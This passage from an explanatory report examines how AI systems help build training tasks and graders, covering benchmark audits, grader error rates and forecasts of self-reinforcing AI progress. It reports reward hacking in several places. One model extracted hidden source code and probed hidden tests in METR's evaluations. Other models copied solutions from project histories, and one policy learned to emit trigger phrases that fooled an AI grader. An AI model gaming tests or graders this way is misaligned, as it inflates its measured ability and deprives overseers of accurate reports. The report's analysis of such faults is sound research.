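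An agent can run for a day on a failed experiment, so OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, help with technical problems and the monitoring of runs had grown noticeably, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. However, the volume of output is a poor measure of who decides, because an instruction to train on invoices next takes only a few words and the code that carries it out can take thousands. If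 an AI made few suggestions but people usually accepted them, it would have a lot of influence that these figures would hardly show.

Neither company reports separately how much AI contributes to designing training tasks. Their totals could rise because agents fix broken experiments faster, even if people still wrote every grader. There is some evidence that checking becomes the limit here too, as quality control does for the companies that sell environments. According to another article in The Decoder, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

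### What spending on people can prove

The payments to Mercor's contractors show that developers expect human work to be worth its price, but not that AI couldn't do the same work. A frontier developer in a hurry may sensibly pay for both a proven supplier and an untested AI pipeline, because the cost is small next to its computing bill. The ban on contractors using AI is also weak evidence that humans do the work better, because a developer that wants a model's opinion can get it directly, without paying a contractor.

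Human and AI work can also raise each other's value. If a model can produce two useful variants of every expert-written task, an expert's hour becomes worth more to the developer, and spending on experts may rise just as AI writes a larger share of the tasks. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) hints at how mixed the business has become. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. (The contractors' pay is probably a separate and much larger item.)

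A developer could generate 99% of its tasks with AI and still depend on the remaining 1% to learn which kinds of work matter and to check whether the graders are right. So a high share of AI-generated tasks doesn't show that the developer could do without the others, either.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same total budget, one with tasks from experts and the other with tasks from AI, and then compare them on work from firms that supplied neither set. The published comparisons use smaller models, and some favour AI. In software, training on bugs that a model planted worked better than training on one particular collection of human-made tasks, and training on SPADE's invented games worked better than training on a fixed set of human-engineered environments. But people had selected the projects in the first case and the skills in the second. If 硅星人 is right that buyers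 now train with and without a supplier's data, the large developers already have some of the relevant results for office work, though they have a commercial reason to keep those results private.

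## When the grader is wrong: audits and incidents

In 2026, audits of three well-known benchmarks found that graders made by people often fail, even after several rounds of review. Comparisons of tasks from experts with tasks from AI therefore shouldn't assume that the experts' graders are correct. Benchmarks test models rather than train them, but developers build many training tasks in much the same way, and a faulty grader in a training task changes what the policy learns.

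### Three audits

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and grades its repair with tests that the project's programmers wrote. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these 500 problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

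Most of the flawed tests were too strict. Tests in 35.5% of the audited problems required particular details of the code, and tests in 18.8% checked for features that the description didn't mention. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

OpenAI sampled only problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs, which is where one would expect to find tests that reject correct repairs. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. This sample also hides the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong repairs, because a model will usually solve a problem whose tests accept almost anything. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites a search for wrong repairs that would pass. The search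 found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it sampled.

People found the flaws during OpenAI's audit. AI helped only with a separate check, which showed that models had memorised some of the problems and solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI did much of this audit. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and earlier attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents investigated these by running tests and inspecting code, then a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken. Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, with five engineers on each, and found 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

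*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about one person's audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This is probably lower than OpenAI's figure partly because OpenAI also counted tests that accept incomplete work.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, has the simplest grader of the three, a program that compares the model's answer with the known one. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one in 20. Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June addressed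 errors in 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed.

The first reviewers may have used a narrower definition of an error, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 5% and 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that every model's score rose on the new version while the rankings stayed similar. The old version had apparently marked some right answers wrong.

### What each kind of error teaches

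A grader can reject correct work or accept bad work. Suppose the grader for the revenue table looks for a sheet named "Rev_Region", but the instruction doesn't mention that name. Four of eight rollouts produce a correct table, but only one of them uses the name. GRPO gives that rollout a score of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38. The other three correct tables become less probable, just like the four wrong ones, and the policy learns to use a sheet name that no other company wants. If no rollout uses the name, all eight fail and the policy learns nothing from them.

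Models can also get past such a grader by knowing things they weren't told. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a required parameter from the project's release notes.

Now suppose the grader checks only that no filled cell differs from the reference. An empty table then passes. At the start, 1% of rollouts leave the table empty, and 40% of the serious attempts are correct. As a simplification, assume that each round of training makes a type of attempt more common in proportion to how often it passes, and that serious attempts don't improve:

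| Rounds of training | Empty tables | Score according to the grader | Correct tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 3 | 14% | 48% | 35% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 0.4% |

The reward rises throughout, even as the policy stops attempting the task. If 95% of serious attempts had been correct from the start, empty tables would have taken about 90 rounds to make up half of all rollouts. A loophole is therefore most dangerous on hard tasks, which supports the concern about reward hacking that Barber and Denain's interviewees raised.

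Random errors do much less damage than systematic ones. If a grader rejects half of all correct tables at random, and the policy solves the task 10% of the time, the chance of a usable group of eight falls from 57% to 34%. Learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi find that this distinction explains most of the apparent contradictions between studies. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. The model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time.

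In these experiments, people chose the tasks and planted the errors, and the AI decided only how to answer. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The choice of model matters, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

Developers can correct for a grader's random errors if they know how common those errors are. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the Cai cited earlier) describes a way to make this correction in the training updates. A small model rechecked about a tenth of the rejected answers to estimate how many were correct, while people chose the tasks, the graders and the correction formula. Gupta and Joshi put the gain with real graders at 1.2 to 2.8 points, and note that nobody has tested such corrections against a loophole that the policy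 can learn to use.

### One model, three time horizons

How much a loophole matters depends on the model, because the model has to find it first. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw loopholes exploited by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness.

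| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 tasks and that the longest take a person about a day, so the two higher estimates extrapolate far beyond the longest tasks. The model decided how to approach each task, and people set the tasks and the rules on cheating. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

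METR was looking for cheating, but an ordinary training grader may only check whether the tests pass. If a rollout earns full reward by reading the expected answer from a hidden file, the policy learns to search for such files. Similarly, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories on SWE-Bench Pro. Agents in a July 2026 incident also appeared to be trying to learn how they were scored.

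### How reliable AI graders are

A language model can grade work that no simple program can check, such as the explanation in a revenue report. Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates for several graders:

| Grader | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Trained scoring model, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
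| Weak language model, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak language model, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, while language models tend to accept wrong answers. The scoring model is an exception, but the wrong answers it was tested on were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to spot. The last two rows measure a weak model's agreement with a panel of stronger models, not with doctors or scientists, so they would miss any mistake that all the models share.

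With the error rates in the second row and a solve rate of 10%, about 78% of the accepted answers are wrong. Training can still improve the policy, because a correct answer is two and a half times as likely to pass as a wrong one. But this holds only while the errors are roughly random, and a policy can learn to trigger some of an AI grader's errors. Some graders accept a single colon as an answer. When researchers trained a policy with a grader that tended to reward standard opening phrases, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". The AI chose and graded the answers, and people supplied the questions and reference answers.

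Stronger graders fall for these tricks less often in some tests, but not reliably. On average, meaningless phrases passed 80.6% of the time with Llama-3-70B as the grader, 14.6% with GPT-4o and 6.0% with o1. But the policy also changes during training. One grader that judged answers without a reference correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. This test used fixed outputs rather than a training run, but it suggests that a grader's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy at the end.

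A grader with 80% accuracy may not be good enough. In one study, training made the policy worse when the grader was right at most 81% of the time and improved it when the grader was right at least 92% of the time.

### AI as an auditor

AI may be better at finding faults in a grader than at grading, because an auditor can take its time, run the code and give evidence that a person can check. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7% of them. The rate was 14.1% for coding and 38.4% for professional work, where instructions and grading are more complicated.

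People then checked some of these findings. They fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major problems and at least partly agreed with 91%. For 25 problems in SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could also read records of earlier attempts, they fully agreed with 92%. If the 73% held across all the benchmarks, at least a quarter of the reported problems would be doubtful, so a developer who deleted every flagged task would lose many good ones.

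Wang and colleagues checked what the auditor misses by using corrections that the maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had made independently. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 14 of the 21 faults they had fixed, as well as others they hadn't. The AI decided which tasks were faulty and how serious the faults were, while people chose the benchmarks, defined the types of fault and reviewed the samples.

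*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports similar results for two scientific benchmarks that experts had already reviewed. AI auditors found 12 defects that the creators of one benchmark later confirmed, and matched 83.3% of the experts' corrections to the other. Wang and colleagues list 54.2% on the second benchmark for the best single model from that project, so the 83.3% probably depends on combining several models. An audit of 50 tasks by five models cost under $15. People set up the audit and confirmed the defects, and the AI decided what to report.

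### Shared blind spots

FrontierMath is the best evidence that AI can find faults that people missed, since its problems had passed review by expert mathematicians. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that experts miss such faults because they take so much context for granted that they don't notice when a task leaves it out. For example, a sales manager who knows how the firm treats returned goods may not notice that the instruction never explains it, but a model that reads only the instruction might.

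That advantage is smaller when a model checks its own work. In FrontierMath, AI looked for mistakes that people had made. If a model wrongly adds returned goods, it can write a reference answer with the same mistake, approve it as auditor and reward the policy for reproducing it. This is harder to detect than a solver that earns reward for agreeing with itself, because the program that compares the workbooks works correctly.

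Using several models as graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If nine graders each erred independently in 15% of cases, a majority would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models shared so many errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that accept incomplete work, but the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. Some of this difference may come from how the two groups labelled tasks with several faults. Even so, the agents seem to have been weakest at noticing the kind of error that does most harm in training. The audit also can't show which faults both the AI filter and the agents would miss, because the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged.

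Repairs need an outside check as well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models wrote new tests for programming tasks, and 61.9% of these tests wrongly rejected the known correct repair. The researchers could detect this because they already had a correct repair. For a new office task, a company could do a comparable check by having an accountant prepare a few correct tables and some with typical mistakes, then running the AI-written grader on all of them. A grader that accepts the table with the returns added would fail this check, even if every model had overlooked the mistake.

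## Forecasts and arguments about AI building its own training

If AI could build sound training tasks and graders without human help, each model could prepare better training for the next, and progress might become self-reinforcing. Forecasters disagree about how soon this could happen, but some of their assumptions can already be checked against evidence.

### Why better environments might not bring a jump

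In September 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that better training environments give no special reason to expect AI progress to speed up. He was responding to people who expected a leap because developers had so far trained models in poor environments and would soon have good ones. Greenblatt thought that better environments had already driven a substantial part of recent progress. He saw a steady trend as the sum of many such advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, so further improvements in environments would help keep progress on trend. Companies that moved staff to this work would also be taking them away from other work that was probably almost as useful.

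He had a similar answer for people who expected AI to cross a threshold and suddenly start building good environments itself. He argued that AI will help people build mediocre environments before it can build good ones mostly alone, so the benefits should arrive gradually. He conceded that AI-made environments, like automated AI research, could start a feedback loop that makes progress faster than exponential, but he didn't expect the effect to show up much in overall progress.

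Greenblatt counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that massively broke the field's trend, or one per decade. If such breakthroughs arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within three years is about 26%. This estimate covers breakthroughs of every kind, so the chance of one in building RL environments is smaller.

His default expectation of steady progress now looks doubtful, at least for Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how the company uses AI in its own research. It found that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential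 RSI in 2027* (2026), writes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is much harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models.

Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant, and AI's contribution grew over time. This fits the gradual process Greenblatt described, though the effect is larger than he expected. The published results don't separate building environments from other research, so they don't show whether his narrower claim about environments was wrong. A sudden gain at a developer that had changed little except its environments would be better evidence against that claim.

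### What a billion dollars buys

Greenblatt still expected developers to get much better environments, because they can afford them. He estimated that OpenAI might spend $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $6 billion. A twentieth of that would be $1.5 billion and $300 million, so he considered a budget of $1 billion plausible. It would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. (He counts a setting together with its task as one environment.)

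He equates $100 with about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for 10 million hours, or about 5,000 engineers for a year. People could do that much work, although recruiting them would take time, and one piece of work can often produce many similar environments. The cost of human labour alone therefore doesn't force developers to hand the work over to AI.

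He also estimated that training on a hard software task might take 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, for a total of $10 to $1,000. He thought it reasonable to spend a similar order of magnitude on building the environment. Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 is higher mainly because Mechanize assumed much more expensive rollouts.

All this depends on how quickly additional environments become less useful, which Greenblatt said he didn't know. In the SynthAPI experiments, more instructions for the same apps soon added very little. If that holds for frontier models, a million environments would be worth buying only if they were varied enough, and someone would have to decide what kind of variety to pay for.

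### Twenty-four hours at 80% reliability

In a footnote, Greenblatt guessed that AI would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to build high-quality environments "mostly autonomously", because human engineers might take a few days to create a new class of environments. An AI with that horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. He expected this in "maybe like 3 years", or around September 2028. By "mostly autonomously" he meant that people provide suggestions and AI carries them out, so people would still have a say in what to build.

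When he wrote this, the best 80% horizon was GPT-5's, at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Reaching 24 hours from there would take almost six doublings, so his guess implied one doubling about every six months. By May 2026, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than seven times GPT-5's. The real increase was probably smaller, because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%.

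Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to 24 hours takes just under three doublings. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026), puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days for the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon grows as fast, it will reach 24 hours around June 2027. If it doubles every seven months, which is close to the longer-run trend, it will get there in early 2028. Both dates are earlier than Greenblatt's, so he was probably too cautious on this measure.

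However, these projections are shaky. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as 2-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Part of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore have come from models moving through a range where longer tasks were barely harder, and they are now past that range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours at 50% reliability, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates can also change severalfold depending on how cheating is treated. METR tracks these results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which doesn't cover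 every new model.

Newer figures from real research look less impressive. In its November 2026 update, OpenAI reports that agents working without help completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours in October, up from 13% in March. That is rapid progress, but Greenblatt's threshold requires 80% on tasks at least three times as long. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and real work is messier. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

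A Russian account of the same OpenAI report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives agents a success rate of 29% at building environments for training and evaluation, compared with 79% at monitoring training runs. People chose the tasks and let the agents decide how to do them. Staff may assign harder tasks as models improve, which would make the success rates understate progress. Still, 29% is far below 80%, and it is better evidence about building environments than a time horizon measured on other tasks.

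### The case for earlier bootstrapping

One of Greenblatt's readers asked why he gave so little weight to AI building environments, which seemed to the reader a plausible way for AI to bootstrap itself. Another asked how sure he was that models were years away from building a challenging environment, such as the software that lets a model play Pokémon.

Their case has become stronger since then. In 2026, Gemini built SynthAPI's 64 apps, and models well below the 24-hour threshold built the other work environments described earlier. None of those systems needed 80% reliability, because they discarded whatever failed their checks. If an agent builds a sound environment 29% of the time and its attempts are independent, four attempts produce at least one about 75% of the time, though a developer would need a way to recognise it.

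Greenblatt's threshold is probably too high for environments that a program can check easily. It makes more sense where checking is hard, because an agent that misunderstands what a firm counts as revenue is likely to make the same mistake in all four attempts.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt said that developers use "huge amounts of AI labor" to build environments, and that AI is fairly good at it "given some sense of what the thing should be". He gave AI more credit than he had before, but he may not have changed his mind, since he had predicted that AI would help substantially before it could work autonomously. The disagreement between the two sides would be clearer if they specified how often people may intervene and who decides whether an environment is good.

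### Deciding which tasks matter

A time horizon is weak evidence of whether a model can choose worthwhile training tasks. METR's usual tasks come with instructions and a way of scoring the result, so the model doesn't have to decide whether a task is worth setting. An agent might do the equivalent of 24 hours of human work to build a flawless copy of an accounting program, with 500 tasks about regional revenue. It would pass such a test even if the firms using the trained model needed help with late payments instead.

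METR's researchers tried to measure judgement more directly in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the results. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models chose what to evaluate and how, while people set the assignment and judged the results. An evaluation, like a training task, needs an instruction, a setting and a grader, so this is a bad sign for AI that designs training alone. However, METR's staff may have been looking for something original, and a training task can be useful without being original.

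OpenAI's researchers also think they are still better than AI at choosing promising research directions, according to the Russian account. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's latest models, but a few in pretraining said agents had contributed ideas. One of them doubted that the human advantage would last long. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents struggle to plan experiments and that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

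These opinions come from people whose own jobs are in question, so they aren't neutral evidence. A better test would be like the one suggested earlier for expert and AI tasks, but with AI and experienced staff each choosing which skills to train. If AI's choices repeatedly did as well as the staff's, it would be hard to maintain that people have better judgement about training.

### Whether learning one skill at a time is a dead end

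Sceptics see developers' spending on training environments as a sign that current AI may lack a general ability to learn. A capable new employee can learn a firm's reporting system from a few examples and some corrections, while a model may need experts to build thousands of exercises for each skill. The sceptics compare this approach with the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Covering every job this way would be expensive and slow, and seems unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

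The reply is that the company and its models can learn as one system, even if each model learns inefficiently. The company finds a valuable skill that its models lack, builds environments for it and includes them in the next training run. If it keeps doing this, it could automate much work without producing a model that learns like a person. AI could also take over more of this process over time, and each new skill might need fewer exercises if models apply what they have learned to related work.

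Cost alone is a weak objection. If 1,000 kinds of job each need 10,000 tasks at $1,000 per task, the total is $10 billion, which the industry could afford because it spends far more on computing. The harder problems are finding out what the jobs require and grading work that has no clear right answer. An automated process that taught hundreds of easily graded skills would answer the cost objection but still leave out much of what people are paid to do.

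In the interview, Patel made the related argument that much of the progress in coding comes from experts' judgement, recorded in environments and examples. He pointed to a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt replied that developers spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. This is a fair reply, because something can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending, but it doesn't show that human data are as hard to replace as oil.

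Greenblatt's better argument was that environments have improved mainly because developers know more about which ones to make and how to structure them. He thinks that removing the last two doublings of expert data would have made little difference. But if he is right, choosing what to build matters more than the labour of building it, and there is least evidence that AI can replace people in making that choice.

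Greenblatt proposed a comparison that could help show how important the human contribution is. In one version, Claude Mythos 5 would build a complete post-training process with the best current methods, internet data and very few human experts. In the other, it would use 2024 methods and a large amount of expert work. Greenblatt expects the first to do quite well. If it did badly, the human contribution would be more important than he thinks. Even a good result would not show how much human judgement is already built into current methods.

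### A feedback loop in numbers

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate whether AI contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computation. AI could speed up research considerably without meeting this condition.

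Their main measure is *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers need less computation to train an equally capable model. Better efficiency produces better AI, and better AI adds to the research effort that improves efficiency again. In simplified form, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort, and $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 6.5 comes from the observed relationship between computation and ECI scores, and means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

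Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each extra ECI point must then raise research effort by at least 15%. To estimate the actual increase, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. Since $4^{1/16} = 1.09$, the fourfold gain is about 9% per point.

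At 9% per point, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points and so raises research effort by about 47%. The next gain in efficiency is therefore also about 47%, and later gains keep shrinking. At 15% per point, each gain would be nearly as large as the one before. The engineers would have needed to become about nine times as productive, instead of four times, to average 15% over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

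However, their conclusion is sensitive to the value of $r$. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year across all of training. At that rate, if research inputs still triple, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9% estimate. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

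The average of 9% may also be out of date. In METR's investigation, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model is less than about five ECI points ahead and research effort really doubled, effort rose by more than 15% per point. Self-reports are weak evidence that it doubled, and faster engineers don't speed up research proportionally if they have to wait for computing. Still, the claim that the feedback is too weak depends on a number that seems to be rising.

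AI could strengthen the feedback by building better environments, which would improve the training data directly. This calculation leaves out that effect because it treats training data as an outside input. When they discuss data as a bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues say that developers are only beginning to learn how to build better environments and that AI could help design future ones.

They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce economic value. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, because a speedup in training a small model is much easier to score than the usefulness of a revenue report. AI might then keep getting better at designing training for AI research without getting much better at office work.

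Greenblatt expects more transfer than that. He told Patel that a model could practise learning on the job in a huge variety of environments and then do the same at an unfamiliar company. Patel doubted that AI could find out whether this had worked, since running a successful business can't be reproduced in a test environment. Greenblatt suggested testing models for a few days on unfamiliar real work, though he accepted that such tests might not predict performance over longer periods. He also thinks AI that was extremely good at research and engineering would transform the economy even if it remained poor at other jobs. If models kept improving at AI research but not at unfamiliar work, that would be evidence against his forecast of broader usefulness.
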